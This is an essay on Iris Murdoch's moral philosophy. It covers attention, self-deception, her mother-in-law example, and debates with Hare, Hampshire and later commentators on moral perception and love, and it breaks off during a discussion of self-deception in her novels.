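# Iris Murdoch on moral attention, self-deception and seeing what is good

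## Murdoch and the moral philosophy she opposed

Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) was a British philosopher and novelist. She held that acting well depends mainly on seeing other people and things truly, and that the chief obstacle is the self, which distorts what we see to protect and console itself. Her family were Irish Protestants who moved to London when she was very young. At Oxford, from 1938 to 1942, she overlapped with Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Mary Midgley, who all became important philosophers. After the war she worked for a United Nations relief agency in Belgium and Austria, where she discovered Jean-Paul Sartre's existentialism. Her first book, published in 1953, was about him. She taught at Oxford from 1948 to 1963 and wrote 26 novels, including *The Sea, The Sea*, which won the Booker Prize in 1978.

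Philosophers know Murdoch mostly for *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), a short book of three essays that all began as talks. The first, "The Idea of Perfection", was a lecture she gave in 1962, and *The Yale Review* printed it in 1964. She read the second, "On 'God' and 'Good'", to a study group in Maine in 1966, and it came out in 1969. The third, "The Sovereignty of Good Over Other Concepts", was a lecture she gave at Cambridge in 1967.

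Her one long work of philosophy, *Metaphysics as a Guide to Morals* (1992), extends the same ideas with a large change. Lawrence Blum points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* that by then she thought moral life also needs plain duties, such as not lying, which bind people however well or badly they see their situation.

### Neutral facts and a choosing will

Many Oxford moral philosophers of the 1950s studied moral language. They asked what a speaker is doing when she calls an act right, and they thought they could answer without taking sides on how anyone should live. Foot later contrasted Murdoch with the rest of them in a remark that Blum quotes: "We were interested in moral language, she was interested in the moral life."

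Murdoch found a picture of what a person is behind the work on language. In this picture, facts are neutral and the same for everyone, and each person adds values to them by an act of will. Morality therefore consists of choices, which other people can see in what one does. G. E. Moore, at the start of the twentieth century, had thought that goodness was a real feature of the world which a person could in some sense see. His successors kept his claim that "good" has no definition but argued for it differently, saying that the word names nothing and works like a movable label. Murdoch said early in The Yale Review essay that she agreed with Moore, not his critics, on almost every point.

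R. M. Hare supplied the theory of moral language in *The Language of Morals* (1952), where he argued that moral statements are prescriptions, which tell people what to do. A prescription is moral when the speaker issues it for everyone in a relevantly similar situation, herself included. She is otherwise free to choose what to prescribe. Two people could agree on every fact about a theft and still prescribe differently, and neither would be mistaken about the world.

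Hare's theory is hard to apply to words like "rude". He and his allies had to split such a word into a neutral description and the disapproval a speaker adds to it. Murdoch denied that the two can be separated. She called these normative-descriptive words, meaning words that describe and evaluate at once, and philosophers since Bernard Williams have usually called them thick concepts. If nobody can separate the evaluation from the description in "rude", then a person who notices rudeness has noticed something that already carries a value, and the neutral facts that everyone supposedly shares start to look like a philosopher's invention.

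Stuart Hampshire supplied the theory of mind that Murdoch opposed, and he is the stated target of "The Idea of Perfection". Murdoch admired him and dedicated *The Sovereignty of Good* to him. In *Thought and Action* (1959) he proposed that philosophers think of people as objects moving among other objects rather than as observers, and take their metaphors from touch and movement instead of sight. He held that an act brings about a recognisable change in the world, and that whatever is definitely real must be open to several observers. He also held that thinking that heads toward no conclusion, in action or in judgement, is barely thinking and closer to daydreaming.

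This view rests on a serious argument, which Murdoch laid out at length before attacking it. On this account, people learn the word "decide" by watching others say they have decided and then act. The word's meaning therefore lies in that public pattern, and anything that passes through the mind beforehand is at most a shadow of the act. The same reasoning applies to anger, jealousy and desire, which leaves almost nothing of the inner life. Only the will remains of the person, and Hampshire wrote, "I identify myself with my will."

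Murdoch thought the argument sound for words like "red", and she agreed that people can be wrong about their own thoughts and feelings. But she rejected the step from there to morality. She challenged it with her best-known example, in which a mother-in-law comes to see her daughter-in-law differently while behaving exactly as before.

Hampshire also took Freud seriously, but he and Murdoch disagreed about what followed, as Anil Gomes (2026) explains in *Iris Murdoch on God, Good, and the Limits of Science*. Hampshire allowed that a perfect psychoanalysis could in theory predict everything a person will do. He thought the person would still be free, because they could always step back from the prediction and decide whether to act as predicted. Murdoch objected that this separates reason from will without good reason. Feelings and imagination can stop someone from seeing properly, and this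 is a failure of neither reason nor will. A man who steps back to consider the prediction may well see it through the same resentment that made him predictable.

Sartre's agent is as free to choose values as Hare's, but need not prescribe them for everyone, and feels anguish on realising that the choice is entirely his own. Murdoch grouped Sartre, Hampshire, Hare and A. J. Ayer together as "existentialist", though only Sartre called himself one. She thought they all identified the real person with an empty, choosing will. She compared the moral agent they described to a shopper who walks in free and responsible, inspects the goods objectively and picks. The shopper is freer if he can tell more goods apart.

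This is a composite, and probably none of the four would have accepted it in full. Richard Moran has disputed her reading of existentialism, though Gomes finds passages in Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* that lend it some support. Murdoch acknowledged that Hampshire never claimed his picture of the person was morally neutral. Still, her case depends on the shared assumption being false, not on the composite describing each of them accurately.

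She gave three reasons for thinking so: people are not like that, the arguments fail to show that they must be, and people ought not to picture themselves that way. Martha Nussbaum adds a practical reason in *Iris Murdoch* (The New Republic). The postwar philosophers wanted to understand how people do good and avoid evil, but they had left out the inner world, where evil very often starts.

### What she took from Simone Weil

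Murdoch found the idea she needed, attention, in the work of Simone Weil (1909–1943), a French philosophy teacher from a Jewish family who came close to the Catholic Church but never joined it. Weil also spent a year working in Paris factories. She believed that everything in nature, including the human mind, moves by a mechanical necessity that she called gravity. In her view, only grace is exempt, and a person opens herself to it by paying attention.

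Weil (1951), in *Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies*, says that prayer consists of attention, with the soul turning all the attention it has toward God. She thought school exercises worth a Christian's time because they train a lower level of the same ability. Panizza (2015), in *The Importance of Attention in Morality*, quotes a passage from the same essay that describes the method. One suspends one's thought and leaves it empty, keeps what one already knows within reach but in the background, and waits for the object, making an effort not to hunt for an answer.

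Murdoch gave a talk on Weil for BBC radio in 1951, and the text was first published in *The Iris Murdoch Review* (2017). She admired Weil but had doubts. Weil treated the whole realm of imagination as delusion, a claim Murdoch thought one could not make. Weil's austerity also came close to eliminating the particular person. Murdoch said that attention is only part of intellectual work, because somebody also has to set the stage for it, and in human affairs that job is never finished for long.

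Justin Broackes, writing in the same issue of the *Review*, argues that Murdoch understood Weil very well in 1951 but could not yet use her ideas. (Murdoch herself later dated her discovery of Weil to the late 1950s.) In Weil's account, God acts in a person when the self steps aside. Murdoch supposed that there was no God, so she needed a version of the psychology that would work without one. By the 1960s she had replaced God with the Good and kept Weil's training largely unchanged.

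Murdoch uses "attention" to mean a patient effort to see a particular person or thing as it is, with "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". That reality is usually another person, but it can also be an animal, a language or a situation. Panizza explains the two adjectives in *Attention in Iris Murdoch (1919–1999)*. The gaze is loving because the looker wants to see the object as it is, without altering it. The gaze is also just, since detached accuracy is not enough and the looker must engage her feelings as well as her reason.

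On most readings, Murdoch also made attention more active, replacing the waiting that Weil described with struggle and repeated trying. Blum reads her this way but notes that Niklas Forsberg places her nearer to Weil. The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because Weil herself, as Panizza observes, called attention the greatest of all efforts, though a negative one. Panizza locates the difference in scale, since Murdoch's version is slower and more ordinary, and makes more allowance for human limits.

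Murdoch also changed Weil's view in a way that seems to matter more for ethics. Weil wanted people to desire that things be as they are, which may mean desiring evil things too, though it is unclear whether she accepted that consequence. Murdoch asked only that people want to see things as they are, which leaves someone who sees a cruelty clearly free to hate it and stop it.

### Her account in five steps

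1. The ego distorts. Murdoch took from Freud the idea that the mind is a self-centred system of energy that runs largely by itself. The ego is the self considered as this system, a set of anxious, self-protective desires that shapes what a person notices and believes. It produces fantasy, a false picture of people or events that comforts or flatters. Someone who holds a false view because it suits him, and hides from himself that this is why he holds it, is in a state of self-deception. Looking inward will not reliably expose it, because the self is unclear: its owner finds only mixed and doubtful motives there.

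2. Attention corrects. When a person's attention goes fully to something else, her self-concern loosens, and Murdoch called this unselfing. The work needs imagination, the disciplined effort to picture what is really there, which she came to contrast with fantasy. (Her vocabulary had not settled in 1962. In one essay she credits clear vision to moral imagination and also tells us to curb imagination.)

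3. Correction is slow. Nobody can change what she sees just by deciding to. Small acts of looking accumulate into what Murdoch called the fabric of being, the whole of a person's habits of thought, feeling and noticing, from which her actions come.

4. What we see shapes what we do. Moral perception means noticing and understanding the features of a person or situation that matter morally. "I can only choose within the world I can see," Murdoch wrote, and someone who sees another's need clearly will often just act on it.

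5. The standard is the Good. This is her name, after Plato, for the standard of perfection by which we judge and improve our view of things. One does not look at it directly but sees other things by it, as Plato's prisoners eventually see by the sun. No one's view of another person ever fully meets the standard, so the work has no end. Murdoch was accordingly a moral realist, someone who thinks that moral judgements can be true or false of a reality that does not depend on our choices.

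A sceptic will challenge the second step by asking why looking outward would give anyone the energy to resist the ego if the ego runs the mind's machinery. On Gomes's reconstruction, Murdoch answers by appealing to ordinary experience. Beauty does sometimes pull people out of themselves, and so does noticing what someone they love needs. A committed Freudian will reply that this is still the ego's energy in another form. Gomes concedes the point but thinks Murdoch was not trying to convert that opponent and was doing something closer to what Kant did when he rested the reality of freedom on our ordinary awareness of the moral law. That seems fair, and it means the step is only as strong as the reader's trust in the experiences Murdoch appeals to.

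The fourth step of Murdoch's argument answers Sartre and Hampshire. Their one good piece of evidence was that a person facing a painful choice often feels a kind of emptiness, as if no reason could settle the matter. They took this for the experience of freedom. Murdoch argued instead that by the time the choice arrives, years of looking have shaped the world in which the person must choose, and most of the deciding is over. The will has little left to do, and the anguish is the person's fright at discovering that the will does not control their personality. On this account, people exercise freedom little by little, all the time. At the ideal limit, she wrote, "If I attend properly I will have no choices."

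An obvious objection is that people can see perfectly well and still not care. A torturer may apply the word "cruel" as competently as anyone. Blum reports a reply from Kieran Setiya, who points to Murdoch's remark that there are two senses of knowing what a word means, one that comes with learning the language and one that requires a much deeper grasp. The torturer knows the word only in the first sense. This reply works, but it has the drawback that anyone who remains unmoved counts as not having fully understood. Murdoch admitted that her theory was circular in this sort of way, but added that the rival theory was circular too.

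She also limited her claims. In The Yale Review she allowed that someone paying a bill is just "anybody" doing the proper thing for ordinary public reasons, and that outward actions matter in themselves. She thought a person sometimes does best to act by rule, without any vision of the matter, and finds that the vision follows.

### Trying to attend and managing it

It is not obvious whether "attention corrects" is a claim about people or a definition. Murdoch said she would on the whole use "attention" as a good word and "looking" as the neutral one, which suggests that someone who looks at a thing and gets it wrong is not attending to it. But in the same paragraph she called attention the effort to counteract illusion, and a person can make that effort and still fail.

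Blum separates two uses of "attention." Attempt attention is focusing on another person as part of trying to see her justly and lovingly. Success attention is actually seeing her that way. Success attention corrects a false picture by definition, but whether attempt attention does so depends on the person and the day, and sometimes it will not.

Blum then finds three points at which things can go wrong. If a woman in an office is in distress, the man at the next desk may not notice, so the question of attending to her never comes up for him. Or he may notice and mean to think about her, but self-absorption and old resentments turn his attention to the wrong object. Within a minute he is thinking about the work that will fall to him if she goes home, or about something she said to him in March.

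The last failure is harder to catch. The man does think about her patiently, but he concludes that she is pretending, because for years he has needed her to be that sort of person. Blum stresses that someone can fail at this point while trying with complete sincerity. The man in the office would say, and believe, that he had looked at her carefully.

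## A mother-in-law looks again at her daughter-in-law

The man in the office never doubts his picture of his colleague, but the woman in Murdoch's best-known example, from "The Idea of Perfection", comes to doubt her picture of her daughter-in-law. Murdoch calls the woman M, for mother, and the daughter-in-law D. Murdoch first considered using a religious ritual, in which a person says "I repent" and the inner consent seems to be the real act. But she decided that religion would bring its own difficulties, and chose a family example instead.

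M, the mother-in-law, thinks her daughter-in-law, D, is good-hearted but unpolished. She finds D pert, too familiar, sometimes rude and always tiresomely juvenile. She dislikes D's accent and clothes, and feels that her son has married beneath him. M is a very "correct" person who behaves beautifully to D from the start, so none of this shows. Murdoch then asks us to imagine that the young couple have emigrated, or that D has died.

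As time passes, M could settle into her grievance and keep a fixed picture of the silly, vulgar girl her poor son married. But she is intelligent, well-meaning and capable of self-criticism. She thinks that she is old-fashioned, that she may be prejudiced and snobbish, and that she is certainly jealous. "Let me look again," she tells herself. She observes D, or at least thinks about her deliberately, and her view gradually changes, though her behaviour stays exactly as it was. She now finds D refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, cheerful rather than noisy, and delightfully youthful.

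Murdoch had reasons for removing every outward difference. If M had started being nicer to D, Hampshire could have said that this behaviour was the moral event and that M's reflections only led up to it. If D had grown up, M's new opinion would only have reflected the change in her. Murdoch also asked readers to leave God out of it, since a believer could say that M's thoughts matter because God sees them. The remaining change happens entirely in M's mind, where nobody witnesses it, and D gains nothing from it. Murdoch still expected readers to feel that M had done something worth doing.

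A real mother-in-law's opinion would probably show in her tone of voice, or in what she forgot to ask about. Murdoch can grant this, because Hampshire's claim was about what thought and action have to be, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

### Has M done anything?

Hampshire held that inner acts get their meaning from public ones. Murdoch wrote out a good version of what a defender of this view would say about M, the mother-in-law.

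If nothing identifiable went through M's mind, "M has changed her mind" means only that, speaking frankly, she would say different things about D today than she would have said three years ago. That could be true of someone even if nothing had happened in her during those years. Since M never does speak frankly, neither she nor anyone else can check it.

Suppose instead that M did imagine remarks, pictures of D, even whole sentences. The defender will ask what makes this a judgement and not, in Hampshire's phrase, a "charmed and habitual rehearsal of phrases". On this view, M's silent words get their meaning from public use, and whether she means them or is parroting them depends on what she does around them. If a man decides on Monday to go away and leaves on Friday, we can call Monday's thought a decision because he left. If an accident stops him from leaving, other things he said and did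 will serve instead. M has no such outward conduct to support her thought. The defender concludes that she has not been active at all, and adds that this hardly matters, since Kant said that the love morality commands is a matter of how we treat our neighbour.

Murdoch replied by appealing to something everyone can already describe, M's struggle, rather than by claiming that M has special access to her own mind. She thought it pointless to keep looking for definite inner events that would satisfy an observer. M may be tempted, for example, to enjoy a caricature of D and have to stop herself. Many novels describe struggles like this, and readers follow them easily. Hampshire's picture has hardly any room for the word "struggle", because it contains only clear thinking and a will that acts, with nothing in between that could resist.

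Hampshire also held that anything definitely real must be open to several observers. Murdoch asked how to establish that M's observers were competent. They would presumably have to know D and be able to tell spontaneity from bad manners. Observers who could do that would no longer be the neutral "anyone" that Hampshire needed.

Her deeper reply is that people develop their own understanding of a concept over their lives. She imagined a man trying to work out privately whether what he feels is repentance. He learned the word from other people, and public rules fix roughly what he is asking. But the answer depends a good deal on his own history, and repentance may mean something different to him later in life. A child might learn the word "love" from the lamb that followed Mary to school, but that would be only a beginning. Our image of courage at forty differs from the one we had at twenty.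 In a later essay, quoted in Katsafanas's *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego* (2024), Murdoch said that courage first looks like daring but turns out to be a working of wisdom and love, which might lead a man to choose a labour camp over an easy compromise with a tyrant. No one could reach that understanding just by watching how people use the word in public.

Carla Bagnoli, in *The exploration of moral life*, thinks philosophers come to believe that moral life consists of public acts because they lack the concepts to describe self-examination or redescription well. A behaviourist could reply that our ease in talking about M proves only that we are used to talking this way, and Murdoch herself quoted Wittgenstein's warning that an irresistible urge to say something does not make it true. But Hampshire had held that unexpressed thoughts are only as real as shadows, and M's reflection seems more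 real than that, since it takes effort, can go well or badly, and is a process most adults recognise from their own lives. So M has probably been active, as Murdoch wanted to say. This does not show that she has got D right, because a person nursing a grievance can also put a lot of inward effort into it.

### A task without an end

Murdoch said that M's task is endless because M will always fall short in applying whatever idea of D she has, and because the idea itself changes as she keeps looking. She may settle on "simple" this year and understand simplicity differently the next, so that the word no longer fits what she means. Perfect knowledge of D is an ideal limit, which M can approach but not reach.

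Hampshire also proposed an ideal limit, but only for intention. His ideally rational man would recognise all his memories as memories and know exactly what he wanted. Hampshire thought only a perfect psychoanalysis could bring anyone near that state. Murdoch objected that this gave the analyst the role God used to have, and that no series of actual analyses leads towards an ideal one. She added that even a full psychoanalytic explanation of M's hostility would leave M free to think about D in moral or religious terms instead.

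An awkward consequence is that, if nobody ever reaches the limit, M cannot compare her view with a perfect one to find out whether it has improved or merely changed.

### Kinder or more accurate?

Murdoch wrote the story so that the mother-in-law, M, is right in her new view of her daughter-in-law, D. In the text that The Yale Review printed, M "sees D as she really is" when she is just and loving, and D's good points are things M has discovered. But Murdoch admitted that in real life it might be very hard to decide whether M was doing well. M might be acting from a sense of justice or trying to love D, but she might also be acting from love of her son or reluctance to think of him as unlucky or mistaken. Some people would say that M was deluding herself, and Murdoch replied only that she was picturing a case in which they would be wrong.

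M's reluctance to think badly of her son's choice is the motive to worry about. She criticizes herself for jealousy and snobbery, which made D look worse than she was, but that doesn't correct for a wish to believe that her son chose well, which would make D look better than she was. M could overcome her jealousy and snobbery and then make this more comfortable mistake, which might feel to her the same as seeing D accurately.

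Katsafanas objects that we have no reason to think M's later view is more accurate, and that impartial observers might side with her earlier one. He also says that Murdoch never claimed the later view was more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with her remark about seeing D as she really is. He relies on another sentence, in which M is trying "not just to see D accurately but to see her justly or lovingly". But "not just" is most naturally read as asking for accuracy and something more.

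But he is right about the lack of evidence, and D's death makes it worse. A living D might do something next week that fits "spontaneous" but not "rude". If D is dead, M has only the memories she formed while she disliked the girl. Murdoch isolated the change in M from everything outward, which gave her a strong case against Hampshire but removed the best way to test whether M had learned anything.

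Katsafanas also describes the opposite case, a man whose moral vision gets worse. Allen, bored and a bit disaffected, starts reading incel websites, where men who call themselves involuntarily celibate blame women for it, and he picks up their stories of how women have wronged him. His colleague Martha, who used to seem harmless and unremarkable, now appears to him oppressive and demeaning. He sees her this way rather than inferring it, just as M comes to see D as cheerful, and to him it presumably feels like discovery.

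Murdoch suggested some ways to tell the two apart, though she never collected them into a test. M begins her second look by accusing herself, while Allen's new picture excuses him. Murdoch also wrote that false conceptions are often generalised and stereotyped, whereas true ones come with "an increased perception of detail". Allen now sees Martha as an example of a type. If M's change is genuine, she should be able to name something D said on a particular afternoon that she had misread.

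Other people can help, although Murdoch was not quite consistent about this. She said that M could not do her reassessing in conversation with another person, but later in the same essay she said that M could get help from someone who knew D and whose way of describing people M could follow. Perhaps the friend can point things out, but M still has to do the looking. Friends can also make matters worse. Murdoch warned that a smart set of concepts may corrupt people very efficiently.

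Katsafanas concludes that Murdoch wanted to free people from defective views, not to offer criteria for a correct one. That seems right in the mother-in-law's case. Jealousy and snobbery shaped her first view of her daughter-in-law. This is a good reason to distrust that view, even if the daughter-in-law really was rude, but a much weaker reason to trust the view that replaced it.

### Words that D can make true or false

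A follower of Hare could dismiss the question by saying that "juvenile" and "youthful" share a neutral core, something like "behaves as if younger than she is", and differ only in the speaker's attitude. On this account, M had the facts right all along and simply went from disapproving to approving. Her second view could not be more accurate than her first, because both contain the same facts.

Murdoch's answer depends on the normative-descriptive words. Bergqvist (2019), in *Companions in Love*, sets out the form that philosophers have since given the argument. People can be rude, for example, by staring at a stranger, refusing to look up, being too blunt with a host or being too formal with an old friend. No neutral description covers all and only the rude acts. They are alike in being rude, and someone who did not understand why rudeness matters could not work out how to apply the word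 to a new case. Philosophers call such a concept shapeless at the neutral level. If they are right, nobody can separate out the purely neutral part of its meaning, which Hare's follower needs.

These words still describe behaviour, and a speaker can apply them wrongly. If D rehearsed her breezy remarks in the car in order to annoy her mother-in-law, she was not spontaneous, however warmly M now feels about her. If she talked over people because she could not be bothered to listen, "gay" is the wrong word for it. M's new words also imply things that her old ones did not. "Undignified" means that D lacked something, while "spontaneous" describes how her behaviour came about, so the two words differ in more than approval. Hare's follower would have a stronger case with Murdoch's last pair, "tiresomely juvenile" and "delightfully youthful". The adverbs mostly express how D strikes M, and it is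 hard to think of anything D could do that would make one phrase true and the other false.

Bergqvist shares Pekka Väyrynen's doubt about how much shapelessness proves. Words for mental states may be shapeless in the same way. If they are, shapelessness is not unique to value, and it is unclear why it should show anything special about morality. This is a problem for anyone who argues from shapelessness to a separate class of moral facts. It is less of a problem for Murdoch, because she did not want a separate class.

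The dispute with Hare goes back to Murdoch's 1956 paper "Vision and Choice in Morality". Hare distinguished adopting a set of concepts from adopting a moral view, and Murdoch denied that anyone could separate the two. She argued that if a moral concept determines what the situation is, taking the concept away does not leave the same situation minus its value. This makes some disagreements very deep, since one side may be unable to see how the other applies a word to new cases, or why anyone would want to. Such disagreements can occur within a family. Murdoch said that to understand what M means when she calls D "common", we need to know M as well as D.

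### Seeing a smile by seeing its lines

Many philosophers who believe in moral perception still treat neutral features as more basic. They say that moral features supervene on neutral ones, meaning that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. On their view, we see the cruelty in a gesture by seeing its physical parts, much as we see a smile by seeing the lines that make it up. A. E. Denham reads Murdoch this way, and takes the moral features to rest on other people's concerns and interests. More sceptical writers think that we perceive only the neutral features and add the moral ones through a quick thought or an unspoken principle, so that we seem to see kindness in a face when we have really judged it to be there.

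Panizza (2019), in *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience*, rejects both views on Murdoch's behalf. She argues that concepts are already at work when we perceive. In an example she borrows from Jonathan Dancy, a car mechanic hears that the water pump is failing, where other people would hear only a noise. The mechanic hears this directly, without inferring it from a noise, because experience has changed what she hears and made her hearing more accurate. Panizza sees no reason why the concept of cruelty cannot likewise be at work in what we see. Once it is, we need not suppose that the lines come before the face, or that people's interests come before the cruelty.

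Murdoch's critics have called M's case too domestic, so Panizza tests the idea on a harsher example. In April 2015, after a refugee boat sank off Libya and more than 400 people died, Katie Hopkins wrote in *The Sun* that the migrants were like cockroaches, and suggested drilling holes in boats. On Hare's model, Hopkins perceives the same facts as a rescuer does but applies a different principle to them. Panizza replies that Hopkins leaves out the fear and the danger, which makes her picture false as well as incomplete. Panizza thinks "cruel" describes the proposal as immediately as "drilling holes" does.

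Panizza's argument is persuasive about what perceiving is like, but less so against supervenience itself. M's case seems to need a weak form of supervenience. D does not change, and nobody wants to say that she turned from vulgar to simple while every other fact about her stayed the same, which is why M's two views of her compete. A philosopher can accept this and still agree with Panizza that M does not have to notice the neutral facts first. Panizza's position also has a drawback, since she says that Murdoch avoids the question of why drilling holes in refugees' boats is cruel rather than answering it. Readers who think it a good question may be dissatisfied.

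The role of concepts in perception does not favour M over Allen either. Panizza allows that an observer's fears can make a refugee look aggressive, just as a better understanding of simplicity can help M to see D. She advises looking for whatever is obstructing vision before trying to say what correct vision would be, and asking who might gain from leaving a concept unused. Katsafanas reaches much the same conclusion from the opposite starting point.

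### Is there a special moral vision?

Gomes points out in *Iris Murdoch: Moral Vision* (2022) that the phrase "moral vision" is ambiguous. It could mean vision of moral things, as colour vision is vision of colours, or vision that is itself moral, as blurry vision is blurry whatever it is directed at.

The first meaning suits the idea that M becomes sensitive to something in D that she had missed. But Murdoch repeatedly said that vision was a metaphor, and she wanted people to see individuals, including blades of grass. The second meaning suits her stress on effort, since M has to overcome jealousy before she can see D at all. Scott Clifton has defended a version of the second meaning, on which attention is a moral achievement whatever its object. Panizza objects that M's first reason to look again is that D matters, and that any improvement in M comes second.

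Gomes eventually abandons the phrase "moral vision". He thinks Murdoch believed in vision and did not need a special moral kind. M's new words for D are ordinary, and few people would list "gay" or "youthful" as moral concepts. Murdoch also refused to limit which concepts a person can keep understanding more deeply. She said a painter might tell the rest of us that we do not know what "red" means.

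If Gomes is right, M's claim to see D better is easier to defend. M needs only the everyday ability to tell high spirits from bad manners, with less interference from jealousy, whereas a special moral faculty would have to be shown to be reliable before anyone trusted it. But it is then harder to explain why her change is moral progress when a birdwatcher's growing skill is not. Gomes would probably answer that perfection is a standard for the birdwatcher too, and Panizza that it matters whom one is looking at.

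### Does love reveal or distort?

Philosophers resist Murdoch's claim that "Love is knowledge of the individual" more than any of her other claims about M. Love is partial, and people in love often judge inaccurately. Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud have argued that bias in what we believe about our friends is part of what friendship is. Murdoch acknowledged the problem in *The Sovereignty of Good*, where she called love "the source of our greatest errors". She was also unsystematic about this claim. *Seeing Reality in Light of Love* (2026) points out that she sometimes treats love as what makes clear perception possible and sometimes as the clear perception itself.

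David Velleman tries to remove the conflict between love and impartial judgement. In *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999) he describes love as an "arresting awareness" of the value that a person has as a rational being. Everyone has this value equally, so the lover does not have to believe that the beloved is worth more than other people. Respect is the least this value requires of us, and love is an optional further response to it. In a passage that *Velleman on Love* (2006) quotes, Velleman says that someone's particular qualities make them real to us as a person, though the value we then recognise is universal. On his account, D's gaiety would be how M finally comes to see her as a person.

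Velleman's account of love offers an attractive description of M, the mother-in-law, but it is probably not Murdoch's. Cathy Mason (2021) gives two reasons in *Iris Murdoch and the Epistemic Significance of Love*. First, Velleman makes love optional, while Murdoch thought morality commands us to love people inwardly and not only to treat them kindly. Second, Murdoch complained that Kant asks us to respect the universal reason in people and not "whole particular tangled-up individuals", and Velleman's love is also directed at that universal reason. For Murdoch, the daughter-in-law's gaiety is part of what M comes to know.

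Mason herself proposes that love, for Murdoch, is a virtue, and that virtues are reliable sensitivities to what is real. Nobody can be sensitive to something that is not there, so love in this sense cannot mislead. The other virtues depend on love because each requires seeing truly, which people do through loving attention. Mason compares two people at *Swan Lake*. One loves ballet and sees graceful arabesques, while the other is bored and sees people jumping about, even if he has better eyesight.

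Katsafanas suspects that this sort of answer is true only by definition. If love counts as real only when it leads people to see truly, we still have no reason to expect loving people to be right. He thinks Murdoch treated love as a motive, not a source of knowledge, and wanted people to see both accurately and lovingly, two aims that can diverge. He suggests that M should first correct the errors that come from selfishness and inattention, then choose the most loving of the remaining views. But choosing between pictures of D makes M uncomfortably similar to the shopper Murdoch made fun of.

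The ballet example also seems to support Katsafanas more than Mason. The ballet lover sees more because she has watched a great deal of ballet, and love explains why she bothered. A critic who had come to loathe ballet after thirty years of it would see the arabesques too. (Murdoch put someone who reads other people sharply and without love into one of her novels.)

Mason has a better reply to the worry that love flatters. She says that M could attend lovingly to D and still conclude that D was unworthy, because a just view of someone may be negative. In *Loving attention* (2014), Susan Wolf agrees that we need not find the people we love wholly admirable, and Mason reports her as saying that the best kind of love sees their flaws clearly. This fits what Murdoch said about justice, but it makes the story of M look a little suspicious, because every one of M's revisions favours D. A closer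 look at almost anyone would reveal both virtues and faults, and a reader who agrees with Wolf might trust M more if she had concluded that D was spontaneous and funny but did interrupt too much.

Sophie-Grace Chappell reads Murdoch differently from Mason. She thinks the existence of evil people, among other things, counts against reading Murdoch as identifying love with knowledge or making love necessary for it. On her reading, Murdoch was interested in knowing as an activity, in the various kinds of exploring that a just and loving person does. This suits M well, because love can keep her looking at D long after politeness requires it, though she may still get D wrong.

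Chappell leaves one difficulty open. If loving attention gives M a special viewpoint, people who do not share it may be unable to learn some of what she knows about D, yet we usually think that others could in principle find out whatever one person knows. Murdoch accepted the restriction. She said that reasons may be reasons for only a few people and be none the worse for it: "I can't explain. You'd have to know her." Allen could say the same about Martha. To do better, M would have to describe what D actually did.

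## Prisoners who mistake a fire for the sun

Before M looks again at her daughter-in-law, she spends four sentences on her own faults, including snobbery and jealousy. Five years after first telling that story, Murdoch used her own reading of Plato's cave in "The Sovereignty of Good Over Other Concepts" to describe people who turn to look at themselves in this way and never get any further.

In Plato's *The Allegory of the Cave* (1963), Paul Shorey's translation of part of Book VII of the *Republic*, Socrates asks his listener to picture people who have sat in an underground cavern since childhood, their legs and necks chained so that they can only face a wall. A fire burns higher up behind them. A road runs between them and the fire, with a low wall along it like the screen that puppeteers work behind. People walk along the road holding up figures of animals and other things, and the fire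 throws the figures' shadows onto the wall the prisoners face. The prisoners know nothing else, so they take the shadows for real things. Then one of them gets free and turns round. The firelight hurts his eyes and he would rather go back to the shadows, but someone drags him up into the daylight. At first he can look only at shadows and reflections in water, then at the things themselves, and finally at the sun.

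Teachers mostly use Plato's cave to explain the difference between appearance and reality. *Iris Murdoch on Plato's Cave* (2021), a guide for schools by Women in Parenthesis, points out that people rarely discuss the fire except as the source of the shadows. Murdoch took the fire to stand for the self. On her reading, the shadows are other people and events as our wishes and fears make them appear, such as a colleague who seems always to be against us. A prisoner who turns round and sees the fire learns that much of this picture came from himself.

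Murdoch thought that people were very likely to stop at the fire. It flickers and is hard to make out, but it is warm and much easier to look at than the sun. A man who stops there has given up some real illusions and may well feel that he has arrived. Murdoch said that recognising the fire's power could be a step towards leaving the cave, but that people could also treat it as the end of the journey, mistaking the fire for the sun and self-scrutiny for goodness.

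The idea that the prisoners mistake the fire for the sun is more Murdoch's than Plato's. Socrates says that the fire corresponds to the visible sun, and his freed prisoner finds the fire painful and doesn't settle down beside it. The case for Murdoch's reading therefore depends on whether it is true of people.

### A system of energy

Murdoch's model of the self comes from Freud. In "On 'God' and 'Good'" she says he saw the mind as "an egocentric system of quasi-mechanical energy, largely determined by its own individual history". Its natural attachments are sexual and ambiguous, and the person finds them hard to understand or control. She thought this was a realistic picture of what Christians had called fallen man.

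Gomes explains the two main terms. "Energy" refers to a mental force that varies in strength and can move from one object to another. Freud used this idea to explain why a dream fixes on one image or why a joke brings relief. A woman who can't risk being angry with her father may instead be sincerely furious with her landlord, and have no idea why the landlord matters so much. "Mechanical" means that the force moves regardless of what is good. Murdoch's concern was that so much of what people do comes from selfish energy, whether or not anything determines it. Determinism as a general theory did not worry her much.

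She also changed Freud's model by not assuming that the self is the only source of the energy. If it were, nothing outside a person could interrupt the system.

Blum writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that earlier British moralists worried about self-interest, or putting one's own advantage before other people's, while Murdoch worried much more about fantasy. A man can give away half his salary and still have a largely imaginary picture of the people around him.

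Much of this picture could hold even if Freud was wrong, because it needs only the modest claim that people's wishes shape what they notice and that people rarely realise this is happening. Readers who think Freud wrong-headed may still reject the whole picture, as Christopher Mole (2006) points out in *Attention, Self and The Sovereignty of Good*, but Murdoch gave nearly the same picture in her cave essay without mentioning him, as something that experience of human beings supports. The talk of energy matters more when she argues that self-examination is a poor cure.

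### How a false picture settles

Murdoch's essays and novels suggest that self-deception happens in a sequence of stages, though she did not set them out in order. Harriet Gavender, whom Katsafanas discusses at length, goes through all of them in *The Sacred and Profane Love Machine* (1974). Her husband, Blaise, has had a mistress called Emily for nine years and has an eight-year-old son with her. Harriet has never suspected anything.

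The process starts with a wish or an injury, and for Harriet it starts with the injury of finding out. Murdoch wrote that the psyche is reluctant to face unpleasant realities and constantly looks for consolation.

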